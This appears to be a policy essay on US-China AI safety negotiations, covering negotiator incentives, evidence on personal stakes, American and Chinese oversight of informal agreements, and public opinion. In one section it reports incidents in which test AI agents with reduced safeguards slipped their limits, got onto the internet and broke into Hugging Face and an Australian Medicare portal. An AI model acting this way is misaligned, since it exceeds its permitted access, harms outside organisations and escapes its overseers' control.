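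The economists Matthew Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, turned Kant's idea into something one can calculate. They define a leader's political bias, B, as the leader's share of the gains from a war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 sees the same balance of costs and benefits as the country does. Take two equally rich countries, each with an even chance of winning. War destroys a fraction C of each country's wealth, and the winner takes a fraction G of the loser's. If neither side can pay the other to keep the peace, a leader wants war when

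(B − 1) × G ÷ 2 > C.

For an unbiased leader, the left side is zero, so the leader never wants war. If a war destroys a tenth of each country's wealth and the winner takes a fifth of the loser's, a leader wants to fight only with a bias above 2. Jackson and Morelli also show that two unbiased leaders can always avoid war through payments or concessions if they can enforce the bargain. When one or both leaders are biased enough, no payment can prevent war.

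A biased leader can still be useful to a country. In the same model, a leader who is more willing to fight can extract larger concessions, so at least one of the two countries does better by choosing one. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress, according to CBS News. He may have meant it or been bargaining, and Chinese officials can't easily tell which. The tactic is risky. Jackson and Morelli find that war can break out when countries choose such leaders without knowing how strong the other side will be.

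### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that unrestricted development of frontier models brings a guaranteed gain of 1,000 units and a 10% chance of a disaster with a loss of 20,000. For everyone taken together, this is a bad bet, because the expected result is 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. Suppose also that the negotiator who decides whether to accept limits would receive 10% of the gain but bear only 0.1% of the loss. The table gives the results, first without and then with an extra personal loss of 1,500, which stands for the negotiator's own life.

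| | Negotiator | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 100 | 900 |
| Loss in a disaster | 20 | 19,980 |
| Expected result at a 10% risk | +98 | −1,098 |
| Loss in a disaster that also kills the negotiator | 1,520 | 19,980 |
| Expected result at a 10% risk | −52 | −1,098 |
| Highest acceptable risk | about 6.6% | about 4.5% |

Without the extra loss, the negotiator has a political bias of 100 and would choose unrestricted development even if the disaster were certain, since 100 − 20 still leaves 80. The prospect of dying lowers the bias to about 1.4, and at a 10% risk the negotiator then agrees with everyone else that development needs limits.

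The negotiator and everyone else still don't agree about every risk. The highest risk that each would accept is their gain divided by their loss, which is 100 ÷ 1,520, or about 6.6%, for the negotiator and 900 ÷ 19,980, or about 4.5%, for everyone else. At a risk of 5%, the negotiator expects to gain 24 and everyone else expects to lose 99. So a negotiator who would die in the disaster may still accept a risk that the public should refuse.

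The example shows that unequal shares can produce a bad decision without malice or ignorance, but not how large the problem is in the real talks. Nobody knows the true probability of a disaster. Officials also don't collect a tenth of the gains from AI. Their gains are mostly political, such as credit for a growing economy or for keeping ahead of a rival. The example assumes that the negotiator cares about nobody else, that gains and losses can be added together, and that people care only about the average result. A negotiator who worries about children or fellow citizens has more to lose than 1,500. At a personal loss of 2,200 the two limits are equal, and above that the negotiator becomes more cautious than everyone else.

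### Doesn't everyone share a catastrophe?

A natural reply to Kant is that a king in an eighteenth-century war could stay in his palace while his soldiers died, but no minister could escape a disaster that ended human control over AI. The example partly supports this reply, because the fear of death changed the negotiator's +98 to −52.

However, people who would lose equally in a disaster may not gain equally from taking the risk. Someone who values their own life at 1,500, as the negotiator does, but would gain only 1 from unrestricted development should accept a risk of dying of less than 0.07%, about a hundredth of what the negotiator would accept.

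The example also understates how far the negotiator's acceptable risk can exceed the public's. If every life counted for 1,500, a total loss of 20,000 would equal about 13 deaths. A catastrophe that killed millions would push the public's acceptable risk close to zero, while the negotiator's limit would stay at 6.6%.

Mistaken beliefs about probability can do as much damage as unequal shares. Suppose the negotiator believes the risk is 5% when it is 10%. The negotiator then expects to gain 24 and goes ahead, while everyone else's expected loss is 1,098. People whose own lives are at stake have a reason to find out the true risk, but they can still get it wrong. Private companies hold much of the evidence about how frontier models behave, and they benefit commercially from a low estimate of the risk. An exchange of testing methods, which Bessent mentioned in November, would therefore address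 a problem that personal exposure does not solve.

The timing of the risk has a similar effect. If half of it falls after the negotiator's natural death, the negotiator's own expected loss halves, and the bet again comes out at +24. Leaving office could spare a negotiator some of the blame for a catastrophe, though not the catastrophe itself. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so he could take credit for an investment boom while a successor dealt with the consequences. Xi has no term limit and may expect to still be in power when the consequences arrive, which gives him a longer view, but he faces no competitive election in which voters could punish him for being wrong.

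The reply is weakest for harms short of catastrophe. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the incident channel would probably deal mainly with events that do grave physical damage or cause large economic losses. His example was a hospital that has to shut down because an AI system has attacked its computers by accident. The patients would suffer most, and they would be unlikely to include senior officials in Washington or Beijing. Without a threat to the negotiator's life, the extra loss of 1,500 disappears and the bias goes back to 100. Such accidents are also likely to be far more common than global disasters, so the channel would mostly handle cases in which the people running it had little personal stake.

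### Does personal exposure change decisions?

Kant offered no data, and his claim is hard to test because politicians who favour a war may differ in many ways from those who oppose it. *No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) compared the votes of US members of Congress who had draft-age sons with those of members who had daughters of the same age. It used votes on conscription between 1917 and 1974, a period covering both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. A child's sex is close to random, so the two groups should have voted alike if the risk of a son being drafted made no difference.

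The researchers used census records, obituaries and other biographical sources to trace 5,737 children of 2,287 legislators. They found 248 votes related to conscription and identified which side favoured the draft in 140 of them, mostly from newspaper reports. On average, legislators took the pro-draft side 58% of the time. Having a draft-age son made them 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to do so.

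McGuirk and colleagues also tested whether having a son changed legislators' minds by making them learn more about war. Legislators would keep that knowledge after their youngest son became too old for the draft, but their support for conscription rose by 12.7 points between the year before and the year after. A separate comparison of legislators with sons just above and just below the upper age limit found a difference of 18.8 points. The age of an only daughter made no significant difference. Legislators with draft-age sons were also no less hawkish than others in votes unrelated to the draft. These results point to self-interest, or at least family interest, rather than ideology.

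The danger to any one son was fairly small. The researchers estimate that 1.2% of those who served died, and that a man registered for the draft had a 0.2% chance of being killed in battle. Legislators also had to consider injuries and the difficulty of getting a son out of service. Still, if risks of this size can change votes in Congress, a negotiator who really believed AI posed a risk of several per cent ought to be cautious.

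The result may not apply directly to AI talks. Legislators knew what the draft was and could imagine a son being drafted, whereas an AI catastrophe has no precedent and experts disagree about its probability. The study also compares exposed legislators with unexposed ones, but a worldwide catastrophe would expose every negotiator, so there would be no comparison group.

The study also doesn't show that exposed politicians make better decisions. In the First World War, when conscription was relatively popular, legislators with draft-age sons were significantly less likely to win re-election, apparently because their voters thought they were too reluctant. Someone with a great deal to lose can be just as unrepresentative as someone with nothing to lose. The findings (McGuirk and colleagues, *Journal of Political Economy*, 2023) are good evidence that private stakes affect public decisions,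 but weaker evidence about which private stakes a negotiator ought to have.

### Who gains and who loses?

The groups outside the talks have very different interests, although the example treats them as one. Most of these groups could be harmed by too many limits on AI as well as by too few.

| Group | Possible gain from fast development | Possible loss if it goes wrong | Possible cost of restraint |
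|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | Revenue and a lead over competitors | Reputation, legal claims, clean-up costs | Later products, lower income |
| Chip sellers | More sales | A collapse in demand after a disaster | Lost sales |
| Workers | Higher productivity and some new jobs | Jobs and bargaining power | Slower growth in pay |
| People whose data or services an AI system hits | Better and cheaper services | Privacy, or access to a service | Slower improvement |
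| Military personnel | Better warning, fewer people in danger | Death through a machine's error | A disadvantage against a less restrained enemy |
| Other countries | Cheap access to advanced models | Accidents and wars they did not cause | Loss of that access |
| Future people | Greater knowledge and wealth | A permanently worse world, or no life at all | A later start to the benefits |

Laboratories and chip sellers stand to make large and immediate gains, which makes them easy to organise. The US government also has a stake in chip sales. When the Trump administration allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025, it took 25% of the proceeds, according to the commentary *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026). This gives the American side a financial reason, in principle, to prefer sales to restraint, but the amount was probably small because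 Beijing told its customs officers to keep the chips out. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 95% to zero.

Workers are more numerous but have less access to the negotiators. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS suggested in May that the two governments could share their experience of AI's effects on society, such as on youth employment, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. He also thought that discussing high-end chips in separate meetings would improve the atmosphere. Employment would be an unusual subject for a safety dialogue, but the people who lose work to AI will not necessarily be those who profit from it. Even if AI produces a larger total gain, they won't be compensated unless somebody transfers money to them.

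Soldiers are the closest modern match for Kant's citizens. They would carry out, and possibly die from, decisions that commanders make with the help of AI. The human-control pledge of November 2026 could protect them from a machine's mistake, but it could also get soldiers killed if an enemy ignored it and moved faster. Whether the pledge benefits them therefore depends on both armed forces keeping it, and neither side can yet verify that the other does.

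Other countries have no seat in the Dialogue but could lose out whether it succeeds or fails. Chinese companies release many open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Beijing has been courting other countries with open-source AI, as Roytburg noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). A US-China limit on such releases might make the world safer, but it would also take a cheap technology away from countries that had not agreed to the limit and could not easily build a substitute.

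Future people cannot take part in any talks, and the example leaves them out unless someone adds them to the 20,000. How much their interests should count is disputed, but giving them even modest weight could make the loss much larger, because a catastrophe might affect every later generation. They would also inherit any benefits, so they have an interest in AI being developed eventually. A delay of a few years would harm them much less than someone who is ill today.

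### Two cases in which outsiders paid

In July 2026 Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models and data, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. The company did not know who was responsible and reported the breach to law enforcement. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced that its models had broken in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

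OpenAI had been testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced. It later said that the models had communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited vulnerabilities to get onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems. Nearly 700 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, took part. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs beforehand.

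Hugging Face therefore had to detect, contain and investigate an attack from another company's safety test. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm, but he asked it for the full records and for $100 million in computing resources to strengthen the cyber defences of Hugging Face's community (Shah, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that it had met him and referred journalists to an earlier statement.

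The Australian case began earlier but came to light later. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent with a task about medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government body, then hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, it wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there began to deal with the email for almost 36 hours.

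Staff then worked for several days, including overnight, to confirm the vulnerability, and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. The government later set up a task force and ordered a rapid review. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October and promised that the company would in future notify those affected immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

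The damage was limited. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records, and Services Australia rated the impact as "low". The case shows who bears the consequences of an accident, though not how severe they can be. Australian officials did the emergency work and people who used the portal lost access to it, but Australians had no part in deciding how OpenAI should test an unreleased model.

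OpenAI bore some of the costs. It said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on a review of past incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, and it faced calls for legal action. These costs give the company a reason to be more careful, which weakens the claim that laboratories simply push the consequences onto others. But most of the costs came after the breaches, and partly because OpenAI had disclosed the breaches. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have noticed without the disclosure. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

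The delay is the part most relevant to the incident channel. Kwon said that OpenAI wanted to understand the facts before contacting those affected. Waiting protected the company from making an embarrassing mistake in public, but the vulnerability in the Medicare portal remained for someone else to find. A government deciding whether to use the incident channel would also be tempted to wait, because a report would embarrass it and mostly benefit the other country.

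The channel might not have helped Australia in any case. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the United States or China. The published texts provide for communication between those two governments and don't mention telling a third country. If an American model caused an accident in Australia, the United States could keep all its promises to China and still leave the Australian government to find out from an email to a public inbox.

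### What restraint would cost

Limits on AI also harm people, though the victims are harder to identify. If a capable model would have helped researchers find a treatment two years sooner, some patients will die during the delay. Slower growth would mean lower incomes and less tax revenue for public services. A person with a terminal illness might reasonably accept a much higher risk from AI than a healthy person would, because they have more to gain and fewer years to lose. "Everyone else" in the worked example therefore has no single acceptable risk, and the 4.5% figure is an average across people whose interests conflict.

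A negotiator who bears the costs of a disaster can also be more cautious than is good for everyone else. Suppose the risk of disaster is only 1%, and the negotiator receives 1% of the gain instead of 10%. The negotiator would still die in the disaster, so they expect 10 − 15.2 = −5.2 and insist on strict limits, although everyone else would expect to gain about 790 without the limits. Similarly, in Jackson and Morelli's model of war, a leader who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1 and be more reluctant to fight than the country is.

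An official could easily end up in that position, because reporters would name whoever approved a dangerous model, while no one could identify the patients a cancelled model would have saved. For now, Washington seems to lean the other way, since Trump talks far more about the value that regulation might destroy. That could change quickly after a serious accident.

How much people would lose from an agreement depends on its terms. Telling the other country about an accident would not delay any medicine, although it may reveal something about how a company works. Exchanging testing methods would do only slightly more harm. A ban on training models above a certain level would do much more, including to many people who had never heard of the talks. Trump's joint guardrails could mean any of these measures, so nobody can yet say whether the public or the industry would lose more from them.

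## What checks can each public apply to its negotiators?

People who would be harmed by a bad agreement have some protection if someone who answers to them can block or change it. In the United States, Congress has strong powers over treaties and spending but weak ones over informal understandings, the only kind of agreement the two governments have reached on AI. In China, the Communist Party leadership controls both the negotiations and the bodies that would approve the result, so public pressure works mainly through the leaders' fear of failure or unrest.

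### Two-level games

A negotiator has to satisfy both the other side and anyone at home who could stop the deal. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. The negotiators work out a tentative agreement at Level I, and each negotiator's constituents decide whether to accept it at Level II. Putnam calls the second step ratification, and the term covers more than a vote in parliament, because a ministry, an industry or a trade union can also wreck an agreement by refusing to carry it out. Ratification doesn't have to be democratic. In 1930, for example, the Japanese armed forces had a special role in approving a naval treaty. The model can therefore describe China as well as the United States.

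A negotiator's win-set is the range of agreements they could get accepted at home. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap, so wide win-sets make agreement more likely. But if the other side knows that a negotiator's win-set is wide, it can more easily get concessions from them.

Suppose China offers to adopt a common safety test for frontier models if the United States sells it a certain number of advanced chips each year. In this invented example, China would accept 100,000 chips or more and the United States would sell up to 500,000, so they could agree on any number in between. If Congress then caps sales at 200,000, Bessent's position is stronger because he can truthfully say that he cannot offer more, and China has to settle for between 100,000 and 200,000 or go without. But if Congress bans the sales altogether, no number is acceptable to both sides, and both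 countries lose the safety test.

Congress was considering a ban of this kind in late 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Bessent has a good excuse for refusing concessions while such a bill is pending, but he may have little left to offer once it passes.

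Putnam also distinguishes between a government that chooses to break a promise and one that breaks it because it can't get the promise accepted at home. He calls the second case involuntary defection. The joint guardrails could fail this way if Trump agreed to limits on American AI companies but Congress didn't pass the necessary law. Chinese officials would have trouble telling whether he had really tried to get it passed.

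Divisions at home can sometimes help governments reach agreement. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to free its oil prices. Putnam found that each policy already had supporters inside its own government, but they were too weak to win without foreign pressure. Officials in Washington or Beijing who want stricter testing of AI models could use the other country's demands in the same way.

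### American approval and reporting rules

American law gives Congress and the public several checks, but most of them were designed for written or legally binding agreements.

| Check | Written, non-binding AI text | Oral understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Senate consent to treaties | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Act | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply |
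| Case-Zablocki Act | Applies if the text is significant or a committee leader asks for it, with a military exemption | Unclear |
| Appropriations | Useful if the arrangement needs money | Little use |
| Hearings | Available | Available, but dependent on what witnesses will say |
| Conflict-of-interest law | Covers officials, but not the president or outside executives | The same |
| Trade advisory committees | Required only for trade matters | Required only for trade matters |

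A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block one if all 100 vote. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate and Republicans 44. Even if every Republican supported a treaty, Trump would need 23 Democrats. But he needs the Senate's approval only if he chooses to make a treaty. Presidents conclude most international agreements in other forms, and Trump does not have to submit a political commitment such as the human-control pledge to the Senate.

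The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 looks more promising. Its current text in the U.S. Code requires a treaty or further legislation before the government can take action under any Act that would "obligate" the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner." This would clearly cover a binding ban on a type of autonomous weapon. But a political pledge creates no legal obligation, and a commercial frontier model may not count as an armament even if the armed forces use it. The executive could also argue that it was relying on the president's constitutional powers rather than on an Act. So a president can probably make the kinds of promise announced in 2026 without breaching this law.

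The Case-Zablocki Act comes closest to covering the talks. Congress passed it in 1972, after discovering that presidents had made military agreements without its knowledge. It requires the State Department to send Congress the text of international agreements that don't go to the Senate for approval. Since September 2023 it has also covered "qualifying non-binding instruments", according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). A non-binding text qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. The State Department must report these texts monthly and publish most of them within 120 days.

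A written protocol for the incident channel would probably qualify. The department's criteria include a text's importance to relations with another country and congressional or public interest in it. The department has already treated a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI as a qualifying instrument. A committee request can also get a text reported. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked for the administration's arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the department included the diplomatic notes in its report the following month.

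The human-control pledge of November 2026 is harder to scrutinize, because neither government has published a text. The Act requires officials to write down the substance of oral international agreements, but it doesn't explicitly require this for non-binding ones, so a senator who asked for the Shenzhen text might truthfully be told that none exists. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could amend the law to settle whether non-binding oral agreements must be written down. The Act also exempts non-binding instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. It is unclear whether this exemption covers a pledge about the armed forces that the president makes himself.

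### How well does reporting work?

The State Department often misses its deadlines for reporting international agreements to Congress and for publishing them. *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, examined 311 agreements and non-binding instruments that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. The department reported 90 of them late, by an average of 2.3 monthly cycles, and Congress learned of one agreement about five months after its conclusion. Non-binding instruments were reported late slightly less often than binding agreements (25% against 30%). The department also missed its publication deadline about half the time.

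According to the audit, an agency must consult the State Department before signing a binding agreement, but for a non-binding one it only has to send the text within 15 days after signing. The Treasury, which leads the incident channel, could therefore settle non-binding terms for it before the State Department's treaty lawyers had seen them.

Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, lists the Treasury among the agencies that appear to report late most often. He infers this from which agencies the auditors interviewed, so it is weak evidence about the Treasury. Hollis, a former State Department treaty lawyer, also thinks reporting has worsened since the audit period ended. He was writing in Lawfare, whose publisher is suing the State Department over missing texts.

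That lawsuit may be more useful to the public than the reporting rules have been. On 31 August 2026 a federal court let most of it proceed, reasoning that people are injured when the government withholds information that the law requires it to publish. Courts have often dismissed challenges to foreign policy because the plaintiffs could not show that they had been harmed. If Lawfare's publisher wins, outsiders may be able to force the government to release a written AI agreement, though not an unwritten one.

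Even perfect reporting would leave the decision with the president. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that transparency is not consent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a breach of the reporting rules also has no effect on the status of a non-binding instrument.

### Spending and hearings

Congress can punish the executive by withholding money. According to Hollis, it did so in 1988–1989 and 2005–2007 by denying funds to carry out agreements that the State Department had reported late. The incident channel would need staff and secure equipment, so Congress could fund it only if the terms were published. This check would be harder to apply to an oral promise about military decisions, which has no obvious budget to cut.

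Congress could also write a stronger law in advance. Congressional Research Service (2023) describes "report-and-wait" laws, under which a president must submit a proposed instrument to Congress before it can take effect. Some of these laws let the instrument take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it, and others require Congress to approve it. Such laws are common for trade agreements, and Congress has also used them for non-binding instruments. A similar AI law would give legislators real power over the joint guardrails. But Trump could veto it, and the Democrats will not have the two-thirds majorities in both houses needed to override him.

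Hearings are better suited to unwritten agreements, because legislators can ask what the two leaders said. The administration may still refuse to discuss private conversations between heads of state. The Nvidia affair shows how much investigations can uncover, as well as their limits. On 19 November the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May. None had been shipped by then. The figure gave the public a much better idea of what the United States might be willing to trade.

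Testimony to Congress produced less. Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November, after Trump lobbied the company's board to take him back. In early December he appeared at two hearings, one private and one public. He did little to ease lawmakers' concerns, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Until January 2027, Democrats can do little more than make requests. Before the September summit, 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to seek common rules with China for testing advanced AI and to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They wanted a formal agreement covering the development, testing and use of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails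 With Xi Jinping*. The summit produced neither an agreement of this kind nor a pause. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which could force officials to explain what they proposed and dropped.

### Do conflict-of-interest laws cover business leaders?

The main federal conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for executive-branch employees to take part in a government matter that affects their own financial interests, or those of their close family or business partners. It covers Bessent and Greer, whether an agreement is oral or written, but not the president or vice-president.

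The law also does not cover a company executive, such as Huang, who advises the president informally. The conflict rules do apply to an executive who joins a federal advisory council as a "special government employee", a temporary post that can be held alongside a private job. The government can waive them if it decides that its need for the person's services outweighs the conflict.

Even for officials, the law covers only a "particular matter", meaning one that concerns specific people or an identifiable group such as an industry. An export licence for Nvidia would count, but a general discussion of AI risks might not. The rules are therefore more useful for preventing a corrupt licensing decision than for ensuring the talks reflect the public interest.

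### The trade advisory committees

Trade officials already have a formal system for consulting outsiders. The Trade Act of 1974 reassured foreign governments by guaranteeing that Congress would vote on trade agreements without amending them. In return, as Putnam describes, Congress got an elaborate system of private-sector committees to advise the negotiators.

A presidential committee of up to 45 members sits at the top, and by law it must include labour, consumer and environmental representatives as well as businesses and farmers. The committees below it cover either broad subjects, such as labour and the environment, or technical matters in particular industries. Members with security clearance can read confidential negotiating documents, and the committees give Congress their opinion of completed trade agreements.

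In 2014 The Washington Post counted 566 committee members and found that 85% represented companies or trade associations. The count is old, and a share of seats is only a rough measure of influence, because the committees report separately and negotiators can ignore them. But the count suggests that businesses have had many more chances than other groups to see a draft and object to it.

Campaigners have tried to change this in court. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the membership of advisory committees to be "fairly balanced". In 1999 environmental groups persuaded a federal court in Seattle to order the appointment of an environmental representative to two committees on forest products. Public health groups later brought a similar case, but a federal appeals court rejected it in 2008 because the law gave judges no usable standard for judging balance. Officials have therefore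 had wide discretion over whom they appoint.

The duty to consult these committees covers trade, so it probably would not apply to a separate agreement about AI incidents. If Greer's office included chip sales or AI services in a tariff agreement, the committees would have a much stronger claim to see the terms. The first outsiders to read the AI terms might then come mostly from industry, while patients, soldiers and the general public would have to wait until the terms were published.

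### Who could block a deal in Beijing?

The Communist Party sets Chinese foreign policy, and the ministries carry it out. Xi heads the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission and chairs the Central Military Commission, so he can make a promise about military AI and order the armed forces to keep it. A separate commission, created in 2023, directs science and technology policy. He Lifeng answers to the same Party leadership and does not have to win over an opposition party.

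Only some agreements need ratification by China's legislature, the National People's Congress. Under the 1990 law on treaty procedure, its Standing Committee ratifies treaties and "important agreements", including political treaties and agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many others. The Dialogue and the incident channel are political arrangements and do not appear to need the legislature's approval. The joint guardrails might need it if they took the form of a treaty or required a change in the law.

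The Standing Committee would be a weak check even then, because the Party controls who sits on it and largely decides what it considers. Its members have occasionally refused to approve what was put to them, as in 1999, when an amendment to the highway law fell just short of a majority. But a dispute over road charges is little guide to how they would vote on an agreement Xi had negotiated himself.

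Regulators may have more influence in practice, because they decide how a promise applies to companies. China's internet regulator can impose many requirements on AI developers without waiting for the legislature, so Beijing can more easily keep its promises. The regulator also listens to industry. A draft of its 2023 rules on generative AI would have required companies to ensure the accuracy of their training data. After companies and scholars commented, the final version required only effective measures to improve it. There is no sign of a similar public consultation on the talks with the United States.

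Scientists can reach the leadership too. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at a study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's main decision-making body. Such advice can change what leaders believe about the risks. But advisers depend on being invited, and an expert who thought Xi had made a bad bargain could not safely campaign against it.

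China's constitution gives citizens the right to criticise the state, but censors and police restrict it in practice. In a 2013 study, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors often left even harsh criticism of officials online but tended to delete social media posts that might bring people together in protest. Their data came from before Xi took power, and controls have tightened since. China also appears to have no equivalent of the Case-Zablocki Act for non-binding agreements, so critics often have only a readout to work from.

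### Does fear of unrest make leaders responsive?

Some political scientists argue that Chinese leaders have to pay attention to the public because they cannot claim an electoral mandate. Their right to rule rests partly on results such as rising incomes and public order. On this view, an AI accident or sudden job losses could threaten the leadership more than a single bad election would threaten an American party.

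An experiment published in 2016 found evidence that fear of protest affects local officials. Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with welfare benefits to more than 2,000 Chinese county governments. About a third responded to an ordinary request, and counties were considerably more likely to respond when the message mentioned possible collective action or a complaint to a higher level of government. At the national level, the government abandoned its strict Covid controls in late 2022 within weeks of protests in several cities, although economic damage and a more infectious variant also gave it strong reasons to do so.

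But replying about welfare payments takes a county little effort, and it doesn't show that Xi would change a foreign policy. The Covid controls had also lasted nearly three years before the government lifted them. Leaders who fear unrest can respond by arresting the organisers, blaming local officials or hiding the failure. Hiding it would be especially damaging here, because a government that concealed an AI accident from its own citizens would probably be reluctant to report it to Washington. A government's performance is also a poor guide to dangers that have not yet appeared. If several years of growth followed a weak safety agreement, most people would have no reason to complain about it.

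Public pressure may also push towards confrontation. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues that Beijing sometimes allows nationalist protests in order to show foreign governments that it cannot easily back down. In Putnam's terms, the leadership displays a narrow win-set to get a better deal. Chinese citizens do influence negotiations in such cases, but the government decides which of them may protest.

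Neither system gives the public much control over an unwritten understanding. Americans have more because their representatives can investigate it and their courts can order the release of documents. Xi can probably carry out a promise more reliably than Trump can, but few people in China could stop him from making a bad promise or dropping a good one.

### How much secrecy do the talks need?

Diplomats have good reasons for bargaining in private. Putnam argues that publicity often brings in groups that would lose little if the talks failed, which shrinks the win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home. A Chinese official who suggested letting foreigners examine a safety test might have to withdraw the idea if nationalists heard about it the next day. Privacy also lets leaders use each other's demands to justify policies they already want. In 1978 the West German chancellor,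 Helmut Schmidt, pretended to resist a policy he privately favoured, and only his closest advisers suspected this. The agreement succeeded, but Schmidt misled German voters about what he wanted.

Some information also has to stay secret for safety reasons. An incident report might describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed, and publishing it would help attackers. Companies may report accidents more readily if their competitors won't see the details.

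But secrecy also protects bad bargains, since the public may never learn which safety measures the negotiators gave up. Putnam's own example of a deal that publicity destroyed is the Reagan administration's attempt to trade arms to Iran for hostages, and many Americans would see its collapse as a reason to favor publicity.

Negotiators need privacy during talks to float ideas that they may later abandon, but citizens cannot judge an agreement, or notice a breach of it, without knowing its terms. American law already allows a compromise. The government must give Congress the required information in unclassified form but may add a classified annex, according to the Senate committee report printed in the Congressional Record (2022). For the incident channel, the public part could list which accidents each country must report and how quickly, and the annex could cover contact details and technical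 procedures.

Secrecy is hardest to justify for the human-control pledge. Disclosing which military decisions require a person would reveal little about either country's weapons, and officers on both sides would need to know this to obey the pledge. The two leaders may have no secret text to publish, in which case they would have to agree on what they had promised before publishing anything.

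## What does the public want, and who claims to speak for it?

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down and meet stricter safety rules, although many also want the United States to stay ahead of China. Public opinion in China is less clear, because no good national poll there appears to have covered AI risk or a deal with Washington. Politicians, company heads, employees, scientists and campaigners all claim to speak for the public. Only the American politicians have to win votes from the general public, and few Americans trust either party on AI.

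### American opinion on the pace of AI

In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

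Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. 47% wanted the companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Another 14% wanted them to keep the current pace and 5% wanted them to speed up, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. In the same poll, 86% said companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

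A Politico poll two weeks earlier found less agreement. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% of 2,064 adults wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. Politico didn't offer the milder option of slowing down, which was the most popular answer in the Quinnipiac poll. Its question may also have reminded people of the downside, since *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's description of the choice as whether to slow down and "potentially fall behind".

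### Safety or a lead over China?

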